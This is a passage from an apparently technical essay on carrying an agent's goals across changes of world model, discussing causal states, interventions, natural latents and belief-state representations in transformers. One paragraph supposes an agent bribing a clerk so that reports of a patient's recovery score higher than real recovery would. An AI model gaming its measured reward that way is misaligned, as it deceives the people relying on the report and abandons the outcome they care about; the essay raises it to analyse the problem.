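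In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) build states entirely from a goal. They define an experience as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference among probability distributions over experiences. A telic state is a set of equally desirable distributions. If the goal is to leave a maze, two ways of behaving belong to the same telic state if they are equally likely to reach the exit, whatever else happens on the way.

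Such a goal survives by definition, but the agent must already be able to state it in terms of observations and actions. A preference about a patient whom the agent never observes does not have that form.

Amir and colleagues also let the agent change its goal to make learning easier. In one simulation, a walker wants to finish in one region and avoid another. When the desired region moves too far away to reach with one small change in policy, their algorithm creates an intermediate telic state and ranks it between the walker's current state and the desired one. The walker can then reach the desired region in stages, but it has acquired a new preference, and translation is supposed to preserve the original preferences.

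### Human reports as a substitute for utility

Two models may lack a common variable for utility and still share an observable that carries information about it, such as a person's report. Suppose a clerk will report whether the patient has recovered, and will be right with probability 0.9 whatever has happened before. If p is the probability of recovery given the history, the probability q that the clerk reports a recovery is:

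q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Any state that predicts the report must therefore determine p, because p = (q − 0.1)/0.8. The new model can apply the same formula to its own forecast of the report, even if it has no variable for the patient. The method would also work with an error rate of 40%, though a small mistake in q would then cause a larger mistake in p. At 50%, the method fails because the report gives no information about the patient.

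This requires a future report that both models treat as the same observable and that distinguishes everything the agent values. If the clerk reports only whether the patient is alive, the state may lose the difference between being ill and being well. The error rates must also be the same after every history. Suppose another clerk always reports a recovery when there is one, but also reports one 64% of the time when there is not. If this clerk's patient has a 0.5 chance of recovery, the chance of a report of recovery is 0.82, the same as for a patient of the first clerk with a 0.9 chance of recovery. A state that predicts only the report merges the two cases, even though their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.9.

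The agent may also be able to influence the report. Treatment that gives the patient a 0.9 chance of recovery makes the first clerk's report favourable with probability 0.82, which the formula converts to a utility of 0.9. Bribing the clerk makes a favourable report certain, which the formula converts to 1.125, higher than the utility of an actual recovery. Even if the result were capped at 1, the agent would still prefer the bribe. To choose correctly, it needs to model how the report depends on the patient, but the new model may not include the patient.

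### Predicting the future and reconstructing the past

A state that predicts only later observations may drop a report once it has arrived, because the report is then part of the past. One alternative is retrodiction, which means inferring the past from later observations. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) defines reverse causal states by grouping futures that give the same probability distribution over pasts.

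Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues (2011), in *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes*, give an example with the symbols 0, 1 and 2. After a 0 or a 2, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, it is 1 or 2 with equal probability. There are two forward causal states, one for histories ending in 0 or 2 and one for histories ending in 1. They are equally likely, so storing the current one takes 1 bit. In the reverse direction, the first symbol of the future determines what one can infer about the symbol before it:

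| First symbol of the future | Probability that 0 came before | Probability that 1 came before | Probability that 2 came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows differ, so there are three reverse states, and storing the current one takes 1.5 bits.

Suppose an agent starts watching the process and cares whether the symbol just before its first observation was a 1. If it first sees a 2, the earlier symbol was certainly a 1, and if it first sees a 0, it certainly wasn't. But both observations lead to the same forward causal state. An agent that keeps a state built for retrodiction still knows the answer, while one that keeps only the forward causal state forgets which symbol it saw, and its probability that the earlier symbol was a 1 returns to 1/2.

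However, retrodiction cannot preserve everything about the past. In every row of the table, 0 and 2 are equally likely to have come before, so no later observation distinguishes a past 0 from a past 2. If the agent saw the symbol and cares which of the two it was, it has to remember the symbol itself, and the target must include that part of the record.

Jurgens and Crutchfield note that forward and reverse states typically need different amounts of memory. Crutchfield and colleagues describe a process that emits a random bit. If the bit is a 1, it emits another 1. If the bit is a 0, it emits a second random bit and then a 1. With fair bits, the forward states need 1.52 bits of memory, the reverse states 1.85 bits, and both together 2.12 bits. Ellison and colleagues found a process with two forward states and infinitely many reverse ones.

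This difference also limits when natural latents can exist. An exact natural latent between the past and the future would be equivalent to the forward causal state and, because the mediation and redundancy conditions are symmetric in past and future, to the reverse causal state. The two causal states would then determine each other. They do not in either numerical example above, so neither process has an exact natural latent between its past and its future.

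Reinforcement learning also uses backward-looking states. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) builds an abstraction from a time-reversed process and uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform.

### Where the target comes from

In condensation, the given variables serve as the target because they determine what counts as relevant. If the given variables are two copies of a hospital's total number of recoveries, a condensation must keep the total but can discard who recovered. The total is enough to compute a utility function that counts recoveries, but not one that gives extra weight to a particular patient's recovery.

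How one divides the data into questions can also matter. Demski considers many flips of a coin with unknown bias, where each flip is a given variable. The version of condensation that measures entropy stores the bias as a shared latent variable. Another version measures the length of written messages. Writing down a single flip takes at least one bit however biased the coin is, so storing the bias saves nothing in that version. If each given variable is instead a block of several flips, knowing the bias allows the blocks to be written in fewer bits, so the bias is worth storing. Demski regards this as a flaw in the second version and suggests allowing symbols with fractional bit lengths.

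According to Demski, two agents have to agree that the given variables exist, but they need not agree on their values or even observe them directly. The patient's recovery could therefore be one of the given variables. But the agents would then have to recognise it as the same variable in both models, so the circularity would return.

A person's values may also influence which questions they ask. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that separating meat from dairy matters, but when planning lunch she still asks which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different meal. Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly holds her old values, because they survive in her state space, the way she divides up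 her options and their possible outcomes.

The opposing view is that a state space only reflects values that come from elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. A designer who wants a robot to walk through hedge mazes can first fix its reward, then choose the state space that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation they require. The reward then explains the state space. A robot built to trim the same hedges would need to represent their height, which the walking robot could ignore.

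Human state spaces have other sources, including language, culture and memory. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving object changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Updating every category whenever one's values changed would also take a lot of work, so people may have good reason to keep old ones. Aronowitz concludes that a person's state space contains information about values that one could not derive from the person's current rewards, and that the state space is itself part of valuing.

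The experiment supports the claim that categories have sources other than reward, but it does not show that those sources are values, since French speakers need not care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz found no studies of whether people's categories still reflect values they have abandoned. She also restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power.

Even so, the argument makes it harder to treat the choice of target as purely technical. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who wants to protect birds but chooses windows by whether they have one pane or two, even though a visible coating would protect birds much better. If only explicit rewards are values, Hamza should change his categories. If categories also express values, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve the conflict by changing either his categories or his explicit rewards. A translation that carried over his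 explicit utility function and rebuilt his categories from a prediction target would resolve the conflict in favour of his explicit values without consulting him.

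## Choosing between predictions from observation and predictions under intervention

After choosing which variables the state must predict, someone still has to decide whether the predictions are for an agent that only watches or for one that acts. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, illustrate the difference with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. In Judea Pearl's notation, the first prediction is P(rain | low reading) and the second is P(rain | do(low reading)), where "do" means that someone sets the reading from outside. The two differ because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure.

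Despite their name, causal states use predictions from observation. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) notes that these states are guaranteed to show what would have happened otherwise only if the observer sees the whole system. If a record contains barometer readings and rainfall but no air pressure, high and low readings give different forecasts and so belong to different causal states. An agent that used these states to guide its actions might try to make it rain by moving the barometer's needle. If the record also contains air pressure, the reading may add nothing to the forecast, in which case the causal states don't depend on it. When part of the system is hidden, causal states identify causes only in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which one variable causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other.

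### Predicting the response to every action

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend causal states to systems that receive inputs. For an agent, the inputs are its actions and the outputs are its observations. Two histories of actions and observations are equivalent if they give the same forecasts whatever the agent does next:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′) for every sequence of future actions

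The classes of this relation are the causal states of the environment channel, the rule that gives the probabilities of future observations for every possible sequence of actions. The ε-transducer consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them for each action and observation. The relation conditions on future actions because the channel only specifies how the environment responds to them. Predicting observations without conditioning on actions would also require knowing how likely the agent was to take each action.

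One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a channel that repeats each input one step later. It has two causal states, one for each possible last input. If the agent chooses inputs by flipping a fair coin, storing the state takes 1 bit. If the agent always enters a 1, only one state occurs and no memory is needed. The ε-transducer still has both states, because entering a 0 would change the next output. A channel that ignores its input and emits the golden mean process needs 0.92 bits whatever the agent does.

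The uniqueness proof for causal states applies here almost unchanged, and these classes of histories need the least memory however the agent chooses its inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield assume that the channel's behaviour does not change over time, and their main results concern channels whose outputs do not depend on later inputs. Kosoy's instrumental states group histories in the same way.

In records used to estimate the channel, the frequency with which an observation follows an action equals the effect of taking that action only if nothing outside the record influences both the action and the observation. An agent that chooses its actions using only its recorded history and some random numbers meets this condition. Records of other people's actions may not meet it. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look ill, and the record omits how the patients looked, the drug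 may seem to cause deaths even if it prevents them.

### Three minimal states for one interaction

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a world model could predict. An environment model predicts observations for any actions, an agent model predicts actions for any observations, and a joint model predicts the actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. Each has its own minimal state, and in general none of the three determines the others.

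Their example is an environment with a hidden bit. One action, reset, replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, and the other, hold, leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit, with any error rate below one half. If the error rate is 10%, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9 after a reset and a reading of 1. If the agent then holds and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 0.988, and a third 1 raises it to 0.999. The probability never reaches 1, and each value gives a different forecast for the next reading if the agent holds again. The environment channel therefore has infinitely many causal states.

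Baltieri and colleagues then attach a fixed controller, which resets the bit and holds it once. If the reading after the hold is 1, the controller holds once more before resetting; otherwise, it resets immediately. It never holds more than twice in a row, so long sequences of matching readings no longer need separate states.

| Model | What it predicts | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Observations, for any future actions | Infinite |
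| Agent | Actions, for any future observations | 3 |
| Joint | The actions and observations of this pair | 5 |
| Environment, with this controller's actions only | Observations, for actions the controller could take | 6 |

The agent model needs one state for each step of the controller's routine. The joint model needs one state before a reset, two before the first hold and two before the second, because each hold can begin with either of two probabilities for the hidden bit. The restricted environment model has five states corresponding to those of the joint model, plus a single extra state for all attempts at actions the controller would not take. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the states of any such restricted model, apart from the extra one, are functions of the joint states.

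The reduction to five states can discard information that a utility function depends on. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 whenever the hidden bit is 1. Just before a reset, the probability that the bit is 1 may be as low as 0.012 or as high as 0.999, depending on the readings. The joint model puts all these histories in one state because the reset is about to erase the bit, so the utility function fails the factoring test. It passes in the unrestricted environment model, which puts histories with different probabilities in separate states because a different agent could hold the bit instead of resetting it. An agent deciding whether to abandon the controller's routine would need this probability, which it couldn't recover from the joint state.

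### A phone call that the agent need not make

The example of the patient in the distant country shows how a possible action can preserve a value. As before, the observer receives one early message about the recovery and then sees only weather, but can now also phone the hospital. The hospital's answer is right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent of errors in the message.

The answer would play the same role as the second message in the earlier example. It would be favourable with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after a favourable message and 0.18 after an unfavourable one. The environment channel's state therefore keeps the message, and the observer's utility function passes the factoring test.

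The possibility of a call also changes the donor's minimal state, which previously did not record whether they had donated. Donating raises the probability of a favourable answer from 0.18 to 0.82, so the state now has to record the donation. An agent that ranks outcomes by that state can again prefer donating, even if the donor never makes the call.

By contrast, if the joint model is fitted to an agent that never calls, its minimal state drops the message, because the agent's records contain the message and the weather but no answers from the hospital. If the agent calls on one day in a thousand, regardless of the message, an exact joint model has to keep the message. But a call's answer shares only 0.32 bits of information with the message, or about 0.0003 bits per day on average, so a learner with limited data could easily miss the relationship.

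Joint states are therefore a poor target for translating values. Two agents with different habits can have different joint states in the same environment, and an agent that changes its habits after adopting a new model may have to translate its goal again. The environment channel does not depend on the agent's habits, but someone still has to decide which actions count as possible. If the list of actions leaves out phoning the hospital, the state will again omit the message.

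The environment channel also has a disadvantage, because two models can fit all the agent's records and still disagree about it. In one model, the hospital's answer depends on the patient's recovery. In another, there is no patient, and the answer would be a coin flip unrelated to the message. An agent that has never called has no data to decide between them. The uniqueness theorem does not apply to this pair because it requires agreement about the whole channel. The two models' states differ, since only the first model's state keeps the message.

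The protection also ends with the last opportunity to call. If the observer can call only once, the state drops both the message and the answer after that call. If the observer can call every day and each answer is independent, the state always has to keep the evidence. It then needs infinitely many values, one for each possible difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable reports, as in the hidden-bit example.

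### A smile seen and a smile produced

In the patient example, considering possible actions adds a distinction that observation alone would drop, but it can also remove one. Suppose a person is joyful with probability 1/2, and joy affects both whether they smile and whether they do something kind later. Each matches their joy with probability 0.9, independently of whether the other does. Smiling itself does not affect kindness.

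Someone who sees a person smile should assign probability 0.9 to the person being joyful and 0.82 to kindness following. If there is no smile, the probability of kindness is 0.18. But if a device moves the person's facial muscles to produce a smile, their joy doesn't change, so the probability of kindness is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Preventing a smile gives the same probability. Classes based on observation therefore separate a smile from no smile, while classes based on intervention put both in the same class.

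When an agent is deciding whether to produce a smile, dropping the smile keeps the agent from overestimating how much joy will result. An agent that mistook the observed relationship for a causal effect would expect producing a smile to raise the probability of joy from 0.5 to 0.9. If joy has utility 1, the agent would give up as much as 0.4 in utility to produce the smile, without making joy any more likely.

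An agent deciding whether to comfort someone loses useful evidence if it ignores whether they are smiling. Suppose that comforting a person makes them joyful for certain but lowers the agent's utility by 0.3. If the agent can see people's faces, it should comfort only those who aren't smiling, for an average utility of 0.8. If it ignores smiles, the best it can do is comfort everyone, for a utility of 0.7.

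An agent does not have to choose between these two uses, because the environment channel's history records actions and observations separately. The agent can therefore distinguish a smile it saw from one it produced. The probability of kindness is 0.82 after the agent sees a smile, 0.18 after it sees none, and 0.5 after it produces one without first seeing the person's face. These three cases are different causal states, and a utility function for joy factors through them. Records that show only that the person smiled are dangerous because they lose the distinction between seeing a smile and producing one.

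### When causal classes are coarser than observational ones

Chalupka and colleagues give a general account of distinctions like the one between a smile and no smile. They consider images that may influence a behaviour, such as pictures shown to a person, where hidden variables may affect both the image and the behaviour. The observational partition groups images that give the same probability of the behaviour when someone merely sees which image is present, while the causal partition groups images that give the same probability when an experimenter puts the image there.

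The causal coarsening theorem states that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that each causal class is made up of whole observational classes. The observational partition may include extra distinctions, but it does not miss any causal ones. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. The theorem assumes discrete images, finitely many discrete hidden causes, and a behaviour that comes after the image and is not represented in it. When the coarsening holds, an experimenter can find the causal classes by testing one image from each observational class.

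A thermostat is an example of an exception. Suppose the weather is either cold or mild, and the thermostat turns the heating on whenever it is cold, which keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees. Seeing whether the heating is on then reveals nothing about the room's temperature, but turning it off on a cold day would cool the room. The observational partition therefore merges "on" and "off" even though they have different effects. If the heater were slightly weaker, the room would be cooler on cold days and the heating's state would predict its temperature, which is why such exceptions have zero volume.

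Chalupka and colleagues' 2014 version of the theorem takes the observational partition as given and states that almost all models that produce it have a coarser causal partition. This is too strong, because two images give the same prediction when seen only if the model satisfies one equation, and have the same effect only if it satisfies another. If a hidden variable affects both the images and the behaviour, a model that satisfies the first equation will usually not satisfy the second. In the thermostat example, once we know that the room is at 20 degrees whether the heating is on or off, it would be a coincidence if switching the heating off had no effect.

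*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) uses a version that Chalupka and colleagues published in 2017. This version holds fixed the causal partition and a second partition, which groups images that are equally likely under every value of the hidden variables. Two images with different effects then lead to the same prediction from observation only by coincidence. The 2025 paper extends this version to continuous outcomes by dividing them into intervals.

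Even the corrected result depends on exact cancellations being improbable, and agents can produce them on purpose. An agent that keeps something it values at a constant level, as the thermostat does, may remove any visible relationship between its actions and that thing. A state built from passive records of such an agent could then omit the actions the value depends on.

The theorem is most useful where experiments are impractical. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) uses it to find large-scale patterns in Pacific climate records. The resulting classes should include all the causal distinctions, but some of their other distinctions may not support causal conclusions. A utility function that factors through the causal classes would also factor through these finer ones.

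Utility functions often do not factor through causal classes, because those classes are built without reference to what anyone values. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) shows this for a related method, which groups outcomes if every intervention makes them equally likely. In the paper's invented figures, smoking Marlboro gives a 0.026 probability of dying before 50 and the same probability of dying after 90. Both probabilities are 0.024 for other brands and 0.001 for not smoking. The method therefore puts the two outcomes in the same class, although their utilities for a non-smoker are −1,000 and 2,050. Averaging these utilities gives the right expected value for the three choices, but would give the wrong one for a new treatment that prevented only early deaths.

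Kinney and Watson propose merging outcomes only if they have the same utility whatever the agent does. They also sort the agent's choices by whether they maximise expected utility. This puts all choices to smoke in one class, although by their figures smoking Marlboro is worth about 43 more than smoking another brand. If not smoking were no longer an option, an agent that kept only these classes could not tell which brand to prefer. Their method also needs the utility function from the start, so it cannot supply one for a new model.

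### What capable agents have to model

A goal can be translated through the environment channel only if both models contain that channel. Two theorems give some reason to expect the models of capable agents to contain it, under strong assumptions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that must make the same decision well as its environment shifts. For example, a photographer might tell everyone to smile, which makes smiles useless as evidence of joy. The agent knows the shift and can adjust its decision rule. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under a wide enough range of shifts, its decisions determine the causal relations among all the variables that influence its utility. One can recover these relations by mixing shifts in different proportions and noting where the agent changes its decision. If the agent is only nearly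 optimal, the recovered model is approximate.

The theorem holds for almost all decision problems that meet two further conditions. The best decision must depend on the probabilities of the variables that influence utility, and the decision must not affect those variables. The second condition excludes the donor, whose decision affects the patient's recovery. The theorem also covers only the causes of the agent's own utility. An agent that cares about crops could satisfy the theorem with a detailed causal model of the weather that doesn't include the patient.

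In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow actions to change the environment. Their agent is given goals that may take many steps, and must achieve each with close to the highest possible probability. They prove that the agent's choices then determine approximate probabilities for how every action changes the state of the environment. For example, suppose the agent must choose between the goal of making an action lead to a certain outcome at most k times in n attempts and the goal of making it do so more than k times. The k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how likely the outcome is. The error shrinks as the goals get longer. The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, because they can succeed without a model from which these probabilities could be recovered.

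This second result favours the environment channel over the joint process as a target for translation. Two agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must approximately agree about what every action would do, including actions they rarely take. The agent that never phones the hospital could do well at its usual tasks without knowing what phoning would do. But the proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, so it does not apply to a patient whose condition the agent cannot see. The earlier theorem does show that an agent must have a causal model of the patient, but only if the agent's utility already depends on the recovery.

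## Working with models that agree or reduce only approximately

The uniqueness theorem for causal states assumes that two models assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, and that each agent keeps every distinction that affects prediction, however slightly. Real agents rarely meet either condition. An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better than the old one, so their predictions differ somewhere. An agent with limited memory has to drop distinctions that barely improve its forecasts.

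### Trading prediction for memory

Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, apply the information bottleneck to sequences of observations. This is a method for compressing data while keeping information about a chosen variable, which here is the future. The agent computes a state R from the past, possibly with some randomness, so as to maximise:

I(R; future) − λ · I(past; R)

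The first term is the number of bits that the state reveals about the future. The second is the number of bits it stores about the past, multiplied by a price λ. In the best solution, the probability of putting history h in state r is proportional to:

P(r) · 2^(−D/λ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the forecast from h and the forecast from r. When λ is large, the penalty on memory puts all histories into one state, which carries no information about the future. As λ falls, the state splits, and in the limit λ → 0 the method recovers the causal states. At λ = 0, there is no penalty on memory, so every sufficient partition does equally well.

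Causal states often require much more memory than the information they provide about the future. In the golden mean process, they take 0.92 bits of memory and provide 0.25 bits of information about the future. Still and colleagues also study a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit recording whether they differ. For histories of three symbols and futures of two, full prediction takes 2.98 bits of memory and provides 0.23 bits of information about the future. A four-state model keeps half of that information with a third of the memory.

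A distinction that matters greatly to an agent may provide even less predictive information per bit of memory. Suppose the past reveals a fair bit V, a single future symbol matches V with probability 0.51, and nothing else in the future depends on V. Storing V takes 1 bit of memory and provides about 0.0003 bits of information about the symbol, so storing it is better than storing nothing only if the agent weights prediction at least about 3,500 times as heavily as memory.

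A noisy copy of V holds less information than an exact copy, and it becomes worth keeping at a weight of about 2,500. The table shows the best state at several weights. In the last column, the agent chooses between two actions, one for V = 1 and one for V = 0, and gets 1 if its choice matches V and 0 otherwise.

| Weight of prediction relative to memory | Best state | Expected utility of acting on it |
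|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | No information about V | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | A copy of V that is wrong 17% of the time | 0.83 |
| 3,500 | A copy that is wrong 9% of the time | 0.91 |
| 5,900 | A copy that is wrong 1% of the time | 0.99 |

The exact causal states keep V because it moves the forecast from 0.49 to 0.51, so the agent's utility function passes the factoring test. But even slight compression can remove V, the only bit that the utility function depends on. We can't detect this from the loss in prediction, which would be just as small if the utility function didn't depend on V.

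The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If V influenced 10,000 future symbols in the same way, those symbols would together carry more than 0.8 bits of information about V, and storing V would be worthwhile at a weight of about 1.2. An agent that judges its states by short-term forecasts can therefore drop facts that have a large effect in the long run.

An agent with limited data has another reason to drop V. Chance patterns in a small sample look like predictive structure, so Still and colleagues subtract a correction that grows with the number of states and shrinks with the number of observations. With this correction, 100-symbol sequences were enough to find the right number of states for the golden mean process. For V, however, the agent needs about 2,500 observations before the benefit of a second state exceeds the correction.

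Compression can also make the state ambiguous. One of their examples repeats the sequence 0011 forever, so its four phases take 2 bits to store. Their two-state model separates the phases followed by 00 or 11 from those followed by 01 or 10. Separating the phases by the next symbol alone takes the same 1 bit of memory and captures the same amount of information about the future, yet knowing the state in one model gives no information about the state in the other. Two agents with identical full models and identical memory limits could therefore keep unrelated bits, and a utility function that depends only on one agent's state would have the same expected value in both of the other agent's states. An agent that can work out the full causal states should translate its utility function through them before compressing. It can then include the translated utility in what the compressed state must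 predict.

### Errors that the natural latent theorems tolerate

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for error in mediation and redundancy, which is essential because ordinary noise rules out exact natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair bit and a copy of it. If a fresh coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the shared information that can be recovered with certainty from each one alone drops from 1 bit to zero. The original bit is still a good approximate natural latent, with an error of 0.045 bits.

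For continuous measurements, the errors may have a floor. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the case of two measurements with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and correlation ρ. It uses the weaker form of redundancy, which lets the latent variable have noise of its own. If the latent variable mediates exactly, the average redundancy error per measurement is at least:

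½ · log₂(1 + ρ)

When the mediation error is zero, the redundancy error approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error. At a correlation of 0.9, the measurements share 1.2 bits of information. The best compromise then has mediation and redundancy errors of 0.18 bits each, and no latent variable can bring all the errors below that level.

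### Why disagreement about the data is harder

The theorems have no similar tolerance for disagreement about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million random bits. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. One agent assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while the other assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

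The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For the first agent, the million-bit message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the second, input and output are almost independent, so a constant is a natural latent with a similarly small error. The two latents differ by a million bits. A longer message and a smaller probability can make both errors arbitrarily small while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

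Mediation and redundancy errors are averages under one agent's own distribution. A case that this agent considers almost impossible adds almost nothing to the average, however different the data would look in that case. The other agent may consider the same case almost certain.

A reader's reply to the essay argues that such a change may be reasonable. A short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain contains few bits compared with the brain, but it can still change neuroscientists' concepts. This is a good defence of natural latents as an account of how concepts change, but it doesn't help an agent that has to carry its values through the change. Suppose an agent wants a certain message to arrive and learns that the channel is broken. It should now want to repair the channel, but a utility function translated through the new natural latent would be constant, so it would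 give the agent no reason to.

Causal states can be equally sensitive to small differences between models. If a better model gives a 0.5 chance that the future symbol matches V, instead of 0.51, the divergence between the models is 0.0003 bits, but V no longer affects any forecast, so the minimal state omits it.

The essay suggests several ways around the counterexample. One is to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of disagreement, although the rest of the theory uses its mathematical properties. Another is to assume a single true distribution and require both agents' latent variables to be approximately natural under it. The most developed is to construct each latent variable by resampling, which means redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, the resampled variables still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but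 the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the data. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of observables grows.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. The data are a set of strings, such as descriptions of the drinks in a bar. A latent string mediates if the string, plus a separate remainder for each item, is a nearly shortest description of all the data. It is redundant if, for each item alone, the string plus a remainder is a nearly shortest description of that item. If two strings meet both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. A customer and a bartender who each find such a string would therefore agree on what counts as "one of those".

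This version does not require the agents to make the same forecasts, but they must have the same data, use the same programming language and rely only on shared background knowledge. That suits an agent translating its own goals, since it can keep its records when it changes its model. But no algorithm can find shortest programs in general, and the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives no usable number for the error.

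An agent that has not yet chosen between models could instead look for a latent variable that works in both. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a weighted average of several models, each of which might forecast share prices. If a variable like "market conditions" is approximately natural for the average and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural in every model. If one of the models produces random prices, the variable fails this test. In the channel example, both the message and the constant would fail, because with equal weights each has an error of about half a million bits. The agent would at least learn that it had no reliable translation, which is the sort of graceful failure Demski asked for.

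### Similar predictions from dissimilar representations

Neural networks provide a concrete case of the same problem, because their internal representations can differ when their predictions are close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that turn each input x into a vector f(x) and each possible output y into a vector g(y). The probability of an output depends on how well the two vectors align:

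P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Many image classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors point in enough different directions, a linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that this need not hold even approximately when the probabilities are only close. They construct pairs of models that always give the highest probability to the same output but arrange the output vectors differently. Lengthening these vectors raises the probability of that output and shrinks the probabilities of all the others, which are where the models disagree. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which would be 1 if they were linearly equivalent, never exceeded 0.001. As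 in the channel example, the models disagree only in cases with very low probability.

A measure based on log probabilities detects this disagreement because it gives weight to the difference between probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if two models are within ε of each other on their measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity normally lies between 0 and 1, so with two dimensions the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25.

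A utility function stated in terms of f(x) could therefore change its meaning between two models that predict almost equally well. One stated in terms of observables is much safer. If its values lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its expected value to √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats. For a divergence of 0.0001, the change is at most about 0.007. Approximate agreement on predictions is thus mainly a danger to goals about latent variables, which are the goals that need translating.

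### What trained networks keep

Experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, show which predictive distinctions training preserves. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states. An ideal observer's belief state is the probability it assigns to each hidden state given the symbols so far. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one such process, Mess3, the points form a fractal.

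Shai and colleagues looked for these points in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 numbers in the final layer, and the predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

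The second experiment used the process that emits two random bits and then records whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol and differ only in later forecasts. Although the training only rewarded predicting the next symbol, the network represented these belief states differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol forecasts. However, the full pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers. Before the output, a network can discard distinctions that do not affect the next symbol, so a search of only the last layer might miss a distinction that the utility function depends on.

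Later studies extend these results. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses ten-symbol sequences from Mess3 to study the effects of scale in more detail. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests open-source language models that encounter such a process only in their prompt. A linear readout again recovered the belief states, and altering them changed the models' predictions. But the next-symbol forecast is itself a linear function of the belief state, so the alterations may have worked only through that forecast. The result also may not hold beyond the processes chosen for the study, which had low entropy and distinctive patterns. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers trained on constrained random walks first compute a sufficient statistic and then turn it into a forecast, and variants of the task share the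 intermediate representation.

None of this work shows that networks discard distinctions that don't help prediction. The regression for Mess3 uses a two-dimensional part of a 64-dimensional space, and the rest could contain anything the network can compute from its input. Researchers would have to test specifically for parity to learn whether a network trained on the golden mean process tracks the parity of a run of 1s. Finding parity would not show whether the network uses it, and a transformer has little need to store it because it can look back at the whole sequence.

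Such experiments cannot show whether a network represents the distant patient or only the message, because the models with and without a patient generate the same data and would train the same network. The network's activations depend only on its input and its training, so they cannot contain more information about this patient than the message does. A readout could still show that the network stores the message.

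### Whether different models converge

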